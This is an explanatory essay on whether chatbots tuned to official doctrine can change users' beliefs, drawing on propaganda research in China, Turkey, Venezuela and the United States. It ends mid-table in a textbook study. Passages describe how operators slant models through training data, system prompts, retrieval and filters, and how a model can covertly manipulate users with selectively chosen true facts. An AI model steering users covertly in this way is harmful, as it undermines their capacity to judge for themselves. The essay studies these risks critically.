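# Can language models trained on official doctrine change beliefs, and what this means for AI persuasion risk

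## What it would mean for a chatbot to inculcate doctrine

A doctrine-tuned assistant is a chatbot trained, instructed or filtered to favour an official or partisan set of beliefs. Governments and companies both have reasons to build one. Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values", and in May 2024 it revealed plans for a chatbot built partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects these cases and adds reports of similar state efforts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

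All of this concerns what the software produces. Whether it changes the people who use it is a separate question. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether official messages convince anybody, and what else they might achieve if they do not.

### Four things that could change

In a hypothetical case, a student asks a doctrine-tuned assistant whether her provincial government handled last summer's floods well. The assistant says it did and praises the officials' devotion to the people. Her private belief could change, so that she now thinks the officials did well and would say so even anonymously. Her stated opinion could change, meaning what she tells a classmate, a teacher or a survey. Her estimate of the government's strength could also change, whatever she thinks of its merits. Finally, she could become more or less willing to act against the government, for example by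 joining a protest.

These outcomes can come apart. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term preference falsification for stating in public a view that one does not privately hold. The private view, in his definition, is the position a person would take in a secret ballot. His model places political positions on a line from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). Each person privately prefers some point x on the line but has to side publicly with one end or the other. She sides with the government when

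f + N(1 − x) > F + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational benefits of siding with the government and with the opposition, and each grows with the share of people who publicly take that side. N is the value she puts on integrity, and it grows as her public stand gets closer to x.

Some made-up numbers show what this implies for a chatbot. Let integrity count one for one, so that N(x) is simply x, and put the student at x = 0.7, somewhat on the opposition's side. The condition becomes f − F > 0.4: she will praise the government only if praise pays better than criticism by more than 0.4. Say the actual difference is 0.3, so she criticises. An assistant that argues her down from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the bar to 0.2, and she switches to praise. An assistant that leaves her at 0.7 but convinces her that nearly everybody else backs the government might raise f − F to 0.5, and she switches to praise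 as well. A survey that she does not trust to be anonymous would record the same change in both cases. (Kuran's model holds x fixed; a persuader tries to move it.)

The gap between private and public views can mislead both well-informed observers and the opposition. Kuran cites a CIA study of September 1977 that judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before his monarchy ended. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that East Europeans made their governments seem invincible by hiding their dislike of them. People therefore judge a sponsor's strength partly by the opinions others state.

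Researchers can partly get around this problem, for example with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the leader. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to reveal her answer to it. The method can be used to estimate the share of a group that agrees, but not what any one person believes. Respondents who suspect that the survey is being monitored may still give a safe answer.

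Willingness to act is even more loosely tied to private belief. Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, points out that people who join a failed protest face punishment, so anyone deciding whether to join has to consider the state's power and the likely outcome as well as their opinion of the government. A person can therefore come to think worse of the government and also become less willing to protest.

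### Three routes of influence

The familiar method is persuasion by argument, in which the chatbot offers reasons and evidence for the doctrine and the user finds some of them convincing. A chatbot has an advantage over a poster because it can respond to the user's particular objection.

With signalling, by contrast, a sponsor shows strength through the costly act of spreading a message, whatever the message says. Huang's example is Xinwen Lianbo, the flagship news programme of Chinese state television. Citizens often dislike and ridicule it, but the state still demonstrates power by being able to put it before the whole nation at seven every evening. A related effect doesn't require a show of strength, because a viewer who believes none of the programme may still think that other people do, and conclude that few of them would join her in a protest.

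It is less clear how a chatbot would send such a signal. Television viewers know that millions of others are watching the same thing, but a conversation with an assistant is private. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. To learn anything about the sponsor's reach, the user would have to know or guess that every permitted assistant answers the same way.

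The remaining route is to control which facts are available. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, divides information control into suppression, which makes some information harder or riskier to obtain, and production, which increases the supply or visibility of preferred material. A single answer can do both. The student's assistant might leave out the number of deaths in the flood and supply four paragraphs on the rescue effort. She could then reason correctly from what it told her and still reach the official conclusion. Liu and colleagues add that models restrict requests, whereas social media platforms restrict posts, so a model's restrictions also affect ordinary tasks such as drafting, translating and organising.

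Omitting facts about the government's conduct can affect what the student thinks of the government, while omitting facts about other citizens' discontent or plans can affect whether she thinks protest could work. The table shows the predicted effect of each route on each outcome.

| Route | Private belief | Stated opinion | Perceived strength of the sponsor | Willingness to act against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
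| Persuasion by argument | Moves towards the doctrine | Follows private belief | No direct change | Falls, because the grievance shrinks |
| Signalling | No change, or moves away if the message is crude | May move towards the doctrine out of caution | Rises | Falls, because the risk looks greater |
| Control of facts | Moves towards the doctrine where the user cannot check elsewhere | Follows private belief | Little change while the user does not notice the gap | Falls, most of all where the missing facts concern other people's discontent |

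The last column shows a fall in willingness to protest for every route, so a fall alone cannot identify which route produced it. Researchers can distinguish argument from signalling by measuring private belief and perceived strength. To distinguish argument from control of facts, they would also have to supply the missing facts and see whether the belief reverts.

Which route a message takes depends a good deal on its style. Huang uses "hard propaganda" for crude, heavy-handed official messages that audiences readily recognise as propaganda, such as posters of stiff slogans or mawkish patriotic films. Soft propaganda is subtler and aims to be credible, engaging or moving. Examples include a plausible news item or a good piece of popular art. He concedes that no precise line divides the two, because what looks heavy-handed depends on the context and the audience. The same assistant can produce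 both. Most readers would recognise a reply that recites the leader's slogans as hard propaganda, while a courteous summary with dates and figures that leans one way is soft.

### Where an operator can build in a slant

Ball and Hackemann compare the main techniques by cost and by how deeply they change the model. Deeper changes generally take more money, access and skill.

- Further training on chosen texts. The operator continues a model's training on a small, selected set of documents, which Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, describe as standard practice for adapting models. A very well-funded operator can go back a stage and select the bulk text from which the model first learns. The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. State-coordinated media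 (news text that a government has scripted or curated) can also enter the bulk text without any plan by the model's maker.
- Post-training, which comes after the bulk text and shapes how the model answers. In the usual form, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as preference tuning, the process rewards the model for the kind of output that people prefer. An operator who picks the judges also picks the preferences. Some developers use written guidelines instead, and those are easier to rewrite. The effects persist, though further training can remove them and skilled users can sometimes get round them.
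- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Changing it costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but leaves the model's underlying knowledge as it was.
- Retrieval from chosen sources. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. If the collection holds only official material, the answer will lean on official material.
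- Output filters, which check an answer and block it if it breaks a rule. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi with a refusal after it had already generated the text.

Retrieval and filters mostly affect which facts the user can get. Training and system prompts can also make a model produce arguments for the doctrine. A user who sees an answer disappear from her screen may draw a conclusion about the sponsor's power that no argument would have led her to.

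### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), separates two kinds. Rational persuasion has open goals and uses relevant facts and sound reasons, which the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation slightly differently, as influencing people who do not fully know or understand what is going on.

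Neither definition fits every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that if "bypassing" means switching reasoning off altogether, as subliminal advertising is popularly thought to do, then exaggeration and guilt trips do not count, although most people would call them manipulative. If it means that the influence is hidden, then nagging and peer pressure do not count, because they are obvious to their targets. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises the opposite problem. People often accept testimony from a source they consider credible without consciously deliberating, and nobody would normally say that the source had manipulated them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a death toll is usually relying on it in this way.

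The hardest case for a doctrine-tuned assistant is the selective use of accurate information. According to the encyclopedia, choosing which facts to present can be manipulative, so an assistant can manipulate users even if everything it says is true. For experiments, a more workable distinction is whether the user can see the attempt to persuade. In overt persuasion, the model openly argues for a position on an assigned topic, while in covert persuasion, someone has inserted undisclosed steering into conversations about other things. Covert persuasion removes the user's cue to examine the argument, though overt persuasion can also be manipulative if the model invents its evidence.

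Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. On their account, manipulation always wrongs its target because it subverts her capacity to decide for herself. It causes outcome harm only if it changes her belief or behaviour in a way that is against her interest, which is closer to what some legal definitions require. An assistant could therefore manipulate many users without changing any of their beliefs. A measured shift in belief shows that an assistant influenced users, but not whether it manipulated them, because honest persuasion can also change minds.

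### How to read the experiments

People who choose a state-backed assistant probably liked the state already, so comparing them with people who avoid it would reveal very little about the assistant. A researcher can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to use the slanted assistant and others to a control group, which uses a neutral one or none. In a large enough study, the two groups start out alike on average, in their politics and in everything else. Any later difference larger than chance would produce is then the effect of the assignment.

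Studies report such differences on different scales. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures the typical spread of answers in the group studied, makes them comparable. Suppose a survey asks people how much they trust the national government, from 1 to 5. The control group averages 3.0 with an SD of 1.2 points, and the group with the slanted assistant averages 3.12. The difference is 0.12 points, and 0.12 divided by 1.2 is 0.1 SD. The average would rise by that much if 12 in every 100 people moved up one step, such as from "neutral" to "agree", and the other 88 didn't change their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, 0.1 SD would be 2.5 points.

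When a population mostly agrees already, its views vary little, so converting a shift to standard deviations makes it look larger. If the SD were 0.6, the same 0.12 points would count as 0.2 SD, and the effect would look twice as large although nobody had moved any further.

Every estimate also has a margin of error, which researchers usually give as a 95 per cent confidence interval. An estimate of 0.1 SD with an interval from −0.02 to 0.22 is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate, so it is weak evidence that the assistant does nothing. An interval from −0.03 to 0.03 would be strong evidence that the assistant's average effect is tiny.

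Finally, people assigned to an assistant may not talk about politics with it. Exposure is whether, and how often, a user encounters the persuasive content. Suppose a researcher assigns 1,000 people to a slanted assistant and only 250 raise a political subject. If those 250 shift by 0.4 SD and the other 750 do not shift, the average across all 1,000 is 0.1 SD. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including people who never encountered it.

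Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people reached is safer than comparing the 250 directly with the control group. People who bring up politics with a chatbot differ from people who do not, so selecting them afterwards loses the benefit of random assignment. Here 0.1 divided by 0.25 recovers the 0.4 SD effect, provided that the assignment had no effect on the other 750 and that nobody in the control group saw the slanted content. The 0.4 SD is the effect on people who have the political conversation, and the 0.1 SD is the average effect across everyone who is given the software to use as they like.

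## Propaganda as a show of strength in China's slogans and political classes

Students at Chinese universities must take courses in ideological and political education, a mixture of Marxism, patriotism and some traditional values. Most dislike the courses. *Political Indoctrination in Chinese Colleges* cites one survey in which 64.4 per cent of students were unsatisfied with the programme and another 17.9 per cent were very unsatisfied. In a second survey, half the respondents found it almost pointless and attended because they had to. The Party itself has a fair amount of support among students, so their complaint is about the courses. If the government ran them only to win students over, it would presumably have changed them by now.

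Some political scientists think governments often have another purpose for propaganda. Lisa Wedeen's 1999 book on Syria under the first President Assad, *Ambiguities of Domination*, is an early statement of this view. In a passage that Little (2017) quotes in *Propaganda and credulity*, she observes that Syrians did not believe the claims of the president's cult and did not have to, but had to act as though they did. A 2015 post on the blog *Abandoned Footnotes* finds a similar idea in the historian Paul Veyne's remarks on Trajan's Column in Rome. The column is thirty metres high and carries 184 carved scenes of a military conquest, but nobody on the ground can make out the scenes above the first two turns of the spiral. Veyne thought the column expressed Trajan's greatness by its sheer excess, and that few Romans would have followed the story.

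Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, interpreted the unpopular Chinese courses as signalling of this kind.

### Why a weak government could not copy the message

Propaganda signals strength only if a weak government could not do the same. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates when this holds. Citizens don't know whether their government is strong or weak. They will protest if they think it is weak and stay at home if they think it is strong. Deterring the protest is worth B to either type of government. Each unit of propaganda costs a strong government c_S and a weak one c_W, which is higher because a weak government has to bribe or threaten editors, broadcasters and head teachers who would obey a strong one.

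Suppose that citizens take an amount m of propaganda as proof of strength. The strong government will pay for that amount as long as c_S·m is no more than B. The weak government will decline to copy it as long as c_W·m is no less than B. Both conditions hold when

c_S·m ≤ B ≤ c_W·m

Suppose B is 10, c_S is 1 and c_W is 4. Citizens can then tell the two governments apart at any m between 2.5 and 10. At m = 5, a strong government spends 5 to gain 10. A weak one would have to spend 20 for the same gain, so it stays quiet, and citizens correctly conclude that it is weak. At m = 2, the weak government would spend only 8 and would copy the strong one, so citizens would learn nothing from the propaganda. If m were above 10, even the strong government would rather put up with the protest.

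Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, because the two types behave differently and observers can tell them apart. Huang (2024), in a review of Carter and Carter's *Propaganda in Autocracies*, uses the same term for his theory that only a ruler with enough power and repressive capacity can signal it with hard propaganda. He applies this to Gabon in the 1990s. Student protests, strikes and pressure from France had weakened President Bongo, who then accepted term limits and legalised independent newspapers, and the state media became milder. Carter and Carter attribute the milder propaganda to the new constraints on the president, but Huang suspects that Bongo's loss of power caused both.

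The inequality does not include the content of the message, so a government could in principle show its strength with good television. But an entertaining programme might air because people like it. If everybody knows that a programme is absurd, viewers can infer that nobody could refuse it. Carter and Carter use this point to explain why different kinds of autocracies cover foreign news similarly. Most viewers know too little about other countries to recognise an absurd report about them, so such a report has little value as a signal. Huang finds some support for this in their data.

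The signal also depends on the gap between the two costs. If c_W fell from 4 to 1.25, only amounts between 8 and 10 would separate the governments, and if the costs were equal, no profitable amount would. Technology that lets anybody spread official messages cheaply therefore weakens the signal, which is one reason to doubt that a chatbot reciting slogans would impress its users.

The theory implies that more exposure to the courses should leave students' satisfaction with the government unchanged, but raise their estimate of its strength and make them less willing to protest.

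### What students remembered from their political courses

Every student had to take the courses, so Huang had no unexposed group for comparison. Instead, he used recall of the course content as a proxy for exposure, reasoning that students who remembered more had been exposed to more of it. Attention varied among the students. Only 8.0 per cent said they had studied even somewhat actively, while the rest listened casually or not at all, skipped classes, or crammed before the exams.

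Because good students remember more of everything, Huang compared students with similar overall academic standing. He also adjusted for family income, Party membership and other traits. He argued that any remaining differences in recall came from incidental causes unrelated to politics, since almost no one took the courses out of interest.

The results fitted the theory. Students who recalled more were no more satisfied with China's system of government than the others, but they were more likely to believe that the regime was strong in maintaining social control and less willing to take part in political dissent.

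The post on *Abandoned Footnotes* objected that able students may both remember more and judge the government's strength more accurately, in which case the courses need not have taught them anything about that strength. A commenter signing as "HF" replied with a passage from Huang's paper on how two students with the same academic standing can still have paid different amounts of attention.

That reply works to the extent that grades measure ability, but they don't measure caution. A student who was already worried about getting into trouble before she enrolled might, for that reason, learn the slogans, think the state is powerful and avoid protests. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who already believes the Party will stay in power has more reason to study its doctrine. Recall, perceived strength and reluctance to protest are correlated in Huang's data, but the data can't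 establish that the courses were the cause. A reform of Chinese school textbooks allows a cleaner comparison.

### Three real messages from 2016

In the experiment behind *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang removed the problem of temperament by letting chance decide who saw the propaganda. In April 2016 he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working site and directed them to an anonymous survey on a website based in the United States. A control group saw no propaganda. Each of the other three groups saw one real message:

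- A poem in extravagant praise of Xi Jinping, which an editor at the state news agency Xinhua wrote after Xi inspected three state media organisations that February. A photograph from the tour came with it, showing a slogan that gave "Party" as the surname of China Central Television and invited Xi to inspect its loyalty.
- An editorial against Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. Its language resembled that of the Cultural Revolution.
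- A report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's 2016 Spring Festival Gala, a four-hour New Year show full of praise for the Party leadership. Online, Chinese viewers had been ridiculing it.

Huang then asked everyone about China's overall situation, the government's responsiveness, its anti-corruption campaign, official propaganda and their interest in moving abroad. He scaled each answer from 0 to 1, reversed the one about moving abroad, and added the five into an index of attitudes. A separate question, also scaled from 0 to 1, measured willingness to join a protest against the government. It used the term "collective walk", a code word for protest that Chinese internet users understand.

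The table gives each group's difference from the control group. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far chance alone tends to move an estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Outcome | Tribute to Xi | Attack on Ren | Gala report | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to country and government (0 to 5) | −0.313 (0.094) | −0.203 (0.093) | −0.053 (0.090) | −0.188 (0.077) |
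| Interest in moving abroad (0 to 1) | 0.061 (0.026) | 0.068 (0.026) | 0.014 (0.023) | 0.047 (0.020) |
| Willingness to protest (0 to 1) | −0.067 (0.034) | −0.084 (0.033) | −0.059 (0.034) | −0.069 (0.028) |

People who saw propaganda thought worse of the government and were also less willing to protest against it. Their willingness to protest fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both combined estimates are imprecise. The interval for attitudes runs from about −0.34 to −0.04, and the interval for protest runs from about −0.12 to −0.01.

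Huang also looked at subgroups by education, political interest, national pride and belief in a strong government. In each subgroup, at least one message worsened attitudes and none improved them. He takes this as evidence against the explanation that the messages reduced protest by winning some people over and leaving the rest with fewer potential allies.

The gala report had almost no effect on attitudes, which Huang attributes to its relatively bland language, but it lowered willingness to protest nearly as much as the other two messages did. That pattern would fit if people dislike propaganda for its tone but fear a state that can get away with an obvious exaggeration. With only about 150 people in each group, however, the pattern may not be reliable. The gala report's effect on protest is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent.

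Many respondents had probably seen these messages before, and Huang concludes that this more likely made his estimates too small. If respondents had been repeating criticism they had already read, the gala report should have had the largest effect on attitudes, because hundreds of millions of people had watched the show and the public reaction was scathing.

A more important limitation is that he reports no measure of how strong respondents thought the government was. He infers signalling because approval and willingness to protest fell together, which persuasion would not explain. But fear might explain it without any change in beliefs about the government's strength. Someone who has just read an attack on a famous critic may decide not to tell a survey that they would protest. They could well still criticise the government, as the respondents did, because complaining about it is much safer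 in China than organising against it.

Nobody in the experiment had to choose whether to attend a real protest. Carter and Carter come closer to measuring actual behaviour, using more than eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. According to Huang's review, protests were less common after more strongly pro-regime coverage. Huang is a little surprised that the effect appears the next day. He is also puzzled by their claim that certain articles in the *Workers' Daily*, a Chinese newspaper dating from the Maoist era, reduced protests in the eastern provinces. Few people read the paper, and its posts on the microblogging site Weibo often get no comments, so the articles may not have reached the people they are said to have deterred. Governments also decide when to intensify their propaganda, so the correlation across countries could partly reflect whatever else they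 do at those times.

If Huang is right about the two effects, a government that relies on hard propaganda gets obedience now but causes resentment that becomes dangerous once its power weakens. He suggests that governments sometimes accept this because they need the deterrent quickly, and notes that China's turn to cruder messages coincided with slower economic growth. He also allows that the messages may be cruder because junior officials with old-fashioned habits find crude propaganda easier to write.

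### When the government changed its mind

In November 2022, protests broke out across China against the "Zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and quarantines. In early December, the authorities dropped nearly all restrictions, and state media switched from defending the policy to promoting reopening. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, used that month to test propaganda on 3,314 Chinese internet users, and registered their predictions in advance.

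Everyone read genuine excerpts from Xinhua. Two groups read only a December message in favour of reopening, which was soft for one group (medical experts compared the new variant with seasonal flu) and hard for the other (stiff slogans and commands). Two more groups read a November message defending Zero-COVID, then the December message contradicting it, with both in the same style. The control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky. Yang and Zhu then described a seven-day local lockdown and asked respondents how likely they were to join a protest against it. All answers were on seven-point scales.

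The contradictory hard messages lowered willingness to protest by 0.230 points. That is about 0.14 SD, estimated roughly from the reported p-value, and is a smaller effect than Huang's. The hard message that only promoted reopening lowered willingness by 0.088 points, which could easily be due to chance. Neither soft condition had a detectable effect.

Yang and Zhu also asked participants whether the state would regard the protest as rightful. Among people who read only the hard message about reopening, agreement rose by 0.241 points. Their explanation is that the central government had just made its wishes unmistakable, so people felt entitled to resist local officials who were still enforcing the old policy. Scholars of China call this "rightful resistance", in which citizens use the central government's own words against local authorities.

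This evidence suggests that the signalling model needs another condition, because a show of strength deters only people who expect the strong party to oppose them. In Huang's survey the protest was against the government itself, but here people could see a powerful central government as an ally. Yang and Zhu suggest that the contradictory messages restored the intimidation because demanding unwavering commitment to one policy and then to its opposite shows how completely the government controls public speech.

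The experiment provides only weak evidence that the two hard conditions differ. The effect of contradictory hard messages is statistically significant and the effect of consistent ones is not, but the gap between them is only 0.142 points, or roughly one and a half standard errors. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that contradictory hard messages deterred protest than to the claim that consistent ones did not.

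The messages had mixed success at persuading people. None of them improved people's view of how the government had handled COVID, and the contradictory soft messages worsened it by 0.163 points. The control group's average was 5.13 out of 7, so there was room for improvement. Respondents who read only about reopening became more favourable to it, by 0.245 points with the soft message and 0.165 with the hard one. Yang and Zhu concede that some of these respondents may already have wanted reopening and now felt comfortable saying so.

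Preference falsification could also explain these results, and the researchers give three replies. First, an autocrat can survive on public lies, so stated views are worth measuring in their own right. Second, people who were merely telling the government what it wanted to hear would have praised its performance. Third, December 2022 was an unusually open moment. The first reply is reasonable for a study of stability but less useful for deciding whether doctrine changes what people believe.

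### Venezuela, Turkey and the United States

China is a relatively stable autocracy, so its citizens have good reason to believe a display of power. In *A difficult test for hard propaganda*, Lutscher and Donnay (2025) tested the theory in Venezuela, where the government's hold on power was more contested. Respondents still read the official images as signs of strength. Images emphasising military support deterred protest most, although the effect was modest, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

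In Turkey, real opposition parties compete in unfair elections. *The Effects of Government Propaganda in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* reports two experiments there with 6,286 people in total. Some respondents watched a patriotic government video, such as one about national resistance from Gallipoli to the 2016 coup attempt, while others watched a slideshow of nature. In late 2022, opponents of President Erdoğan who saw the propaganda were angrier and more anxious than those who saw the slideshow, and their willingness to join an anti-government protest was 0.22 standard deviations lower. The researchers repeated the experiment in April and May 2023, during a close election campaign. The propaganda again made opponents angrier and more anxious, but its effect on willingness to protest was no longer distinguishable from zero.

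Anger usually pushes people towards protest and anxiety holds them back, so the total effect depends on which is stronger. During the campaign, opponents could also see that many others were already mobilised, which may have mattered more than a video. That explanation came after the results, and the two samples differed in other ways. The videos also strengthened the sense of belonging to society among Erdoğan's supporters, by about 0.4 SD, and to a lesser degree among his opponents, an effect that signalling theory leaves out.

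In these experiments, at least, opponents do not seem to have hidden their intentions. The 2023 survey included a list experiment on protest, and respondents were, if anything, more willing to say they would protest when asked directly.

The American case separates perceived strength from deterrence. In *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, Lutscher and Donnay surveyed 1,019 Americans from 12 to 16 June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. Each respondent saw two of three official pictures of President Trump side by side. One showed him walking with his senior officials and a general, another showed him addressing police, and the third was an ordinary photograph of him at his desk in the Oval Office.

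Trump's supporters thought both displays of power projected more strength than the desk photograph. His opponents thought the same of the police picture, although they rated all three as rather weak. But they also said the displays made them more willing to protest, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the picture with officials and 0.05 for the one with police. Many respondents had already seen the pictures in the news, so the figures measure reactions to a style of communication more than the effect of one new image.

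In the model, an American who concludes that the president is strong has not learned that protesting will do her much harm, because the law protects her right to protest. The picture also gives her a new grievance. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* (Lutscher, Dræge, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from the Venezuelan, Turkish and American experiments together that the effect depends on the type of regime and the political situation.

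### Fear of the state or doubts about other people

Propaganda might instead deter people who only suspect that it has worked on their neighbours, through what researchers call its presumed influence on others.

In July and August 2018, researchers tested the idea on 895 Chinese internet users. Four groups each saw one state media message: a polished one-minute video about China's achievements, an article on the country's generosity with its space station, an article calling China the world's largest democracy, or a report on the worldwide popularity of Xi's book. A fifth group saw nothing. Respondents gave their own views, then estimated how an average person who had seen the same material would answer.

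The messages raised respondents' own support for the government by 3.9 percentage points, after adjustment for their backgrounds, and the support they attributed to the average person by 9.2 points. The gap was wider for the government's ability to keep order. Respondents' own assessment did not change, but their estimate of other people's assessment rose by 6.7 points. They also expected others to be less willing to protest.

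But their own willingness to protest did not change. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects: lower expectations of other people reduced willingness, while in some groups the message itself increased it, perhaps because praise of the nation made injustice at home seem more intolerable. Separating these effects requires assuming that no unmeasured trait influenced both what respondents expected of others and what they would do themselves, which random assignment of the messages cannot guarantee.

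These results also fit poorly with signalling theory, because none of the four messages made respondents think the state was better able to keep order. Signalling theory mainly concerns crude propaganda, and some of these messages were more appealing than the poem or the 2016 editorial. Even so, the results directly measure an effect that Huang had to infer in his 2018 article, and the effect was zero.

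Little asks what would happen if a minority really did believe the propaganda. In his model, the government's true performance is θ, and propaganda adds m, so citizens observe s = θ + m. Each citizen then chooses how much public support to show, a. She wants her choice to match the government's true performance, but also to match the average choice of everyone else, ā. Her payoff is

−λ(a − ā)² − (1 − λ)(a − θ)²

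Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on fitting in. A share ε of citizens is credulous and takes s at face value. The rest know about the propaganda and can work out θ exactly. If the credulous suspect nothing, the informed citizens end up acting as if they believed the following share of the exaggeration:

λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))

Suppose that the government's true performance is 4 and propaganda inflates it to 6. A quarter of citizens are credulous, and λ is 0.75. The share is then 0.1875 divided by 0.4375, or about 43 per cent, so informed citizens behave as if the figure were about 4.9, although they know it is 4. If λ rises to 0.95, they behave as if it were nearly 5.7. As λ approaches 1, their behaviour approaches that of the credulous, and in Little's phrase "the blind lead the sighted". Informed citizens can adjust to the credulous because they can predict what the credulous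 will do, but the credulous don't know the true figure and so can't act on it.

In an extension of the model, propaganda fools nobody, but some citizens mistakenly think it fools others, and the outcome is similar. The 2018 respondents held roughly this belief, since they thought propaganda worked better on the average person than it had on them.

Little and Huang differ over what heavy propaganda implies. In Huang's signalling model, it signals strength. In Little's model, the government tends to produce more propaganda when citizens respond less. Where many people are credulous and eager to fit in, the government has a reason to hold back, because wilder exaggeration would make the credulous suspicious and the others would follow them. An observer therefore can't tell from the number of slogans whether they are working.

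Researchers could distinguish these accounts by showing all respondents the same crude message and telling half of them, truthfully, that millions had seen it and few believed it. This information should make little difference if the message deters because the state was able to impose it on millions, but it should remove much of the effect if the message deters because people think their neighbours believe it.

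## How new textbooks changed Chinese students' stated beliefs

In 2004, teenagers entering senior high school in Shandong, Ningxia, Hainan and Guangdong received new politics textbooks. Students a year ahead of them kept the old ones until they graduated. The other provinces switched in later years, all but Shanghai by 2010. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this timetable to estimate how the new books changed students' political views. The study is the strongest evidence that official teaching can persuade people, but in Huang's survey of university political courses, students who remembered more of the doctrine were no more satisfied with China's system of government.

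### What the new books said

The government openly sought to shape opinion. The Ministry of Education said schooling should form "a correct worldview" in students, and the chair of the committee that rewrote the politics course expected the textbook to "influence an entire generation of young people". Cantoni and colleagues compared the old and new textbooks and found changes on five subjects that official documents had named as priorities.

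One new section says the government's authority comes from respect for the rule of law. Other sections describe elections for village heads and local congresses and urge students to cherish their vote. They also warn that political participation becomes disorderly without the Party's leadership. The economics volume calls state-owned enterprises "the backbone of China's domestic economy" and says that unaided markets cause waste, instability and wide income gaps. Other passages praise the unity of China's ethnic groups and recommend green consumption.

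The word "democracy" appears 11 times in the old books and 282 times in the new ones, which are about a fifth longer. "Election" rises from 2 to 120, and "market economy" falls from 208 to 67. The guidelines for the college entrance examination changed to match, so students had to learn the new material whatever they thought of it.

Both groups of students studied official doctrine, one in an older version and the other in a revised one, so comparing them can't show how either group differs from people who never had political lessons.

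### How the timetable isolates the effect

The researchers tested whether views differed more between neighbouring year groups where the textbooks changed than where they did not. Directly comparing students who used the new textbooks with those who used the old ones would have been misleading, because the students with new textbooks were younger and came more often from richer provinces, which tended to switch earlier.

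Suppose students rate how democratic China is from 1 to 10 (the numbers here are made up). Province A introduces the new books for students who enter in 2008, and province B waits until 2009. In A, the average rises from 5.0 among 2007 entrants to 5.4 among 2008 entrants. In B, where both groups used the old books, it rises from 4.8 to 4.9. The books can't explain B's rise of 0.1, which may mean that younger students are a little more content. If A would have had the same rise anyway, the books account for the other 0.3 of its rise.

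Economists call this method difference in differences. With many provinces and several year groups, it becomes a regression:

y = γ_c + δ_p + β·New_cp + ε

Here y is the answer of a student who entered high school in year c in province p. γ_c is what all students who entered that year have in common, and δ_p is what all students from that province have in common. New_cp is 1 if that year group in that province used the new books and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the books. ε is everything else about the student.

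For an online survey in April and May 2013, Cantoni and colleagues emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, one of China's most selective institutions, and 1,954 (18.6 per cent) completed it. These students had entered high school between 2006 and 2009 in 29 provinces. In 13 of those provinces, the sample included both students who had used the old textbooks and students who had used the new ones. Most of the students had been out of school for one to four years, so any effect had lasted beyond the exam.

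Provinces switched once they had trained teachers and prepared materials, so the dates were not random. The estimate would still hold unless some event affected the first year group to use the new books in a province but not the group one year older. An earthquake or a corruption scandal would normally affect both. Views differed little among the year groups before the switch, then jumped with the first group to use the new books. About 94 per cent of students picked out the cover of the textbook they should have used according to the timetable, and students reported no significant change in how their teachers taught.

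### What moved and what did not

The table converts the main results to standard deviations. Positive numbers indicate shifts in the direction the government wanted. The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of the new books (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| Seeing officials as civic-minded and bribery as rare | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
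| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Doubting the political judgement of ordinary people | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.34 |
| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Feeling Chinese more than a world citizen | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.03 |
| Political activity | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |
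| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |

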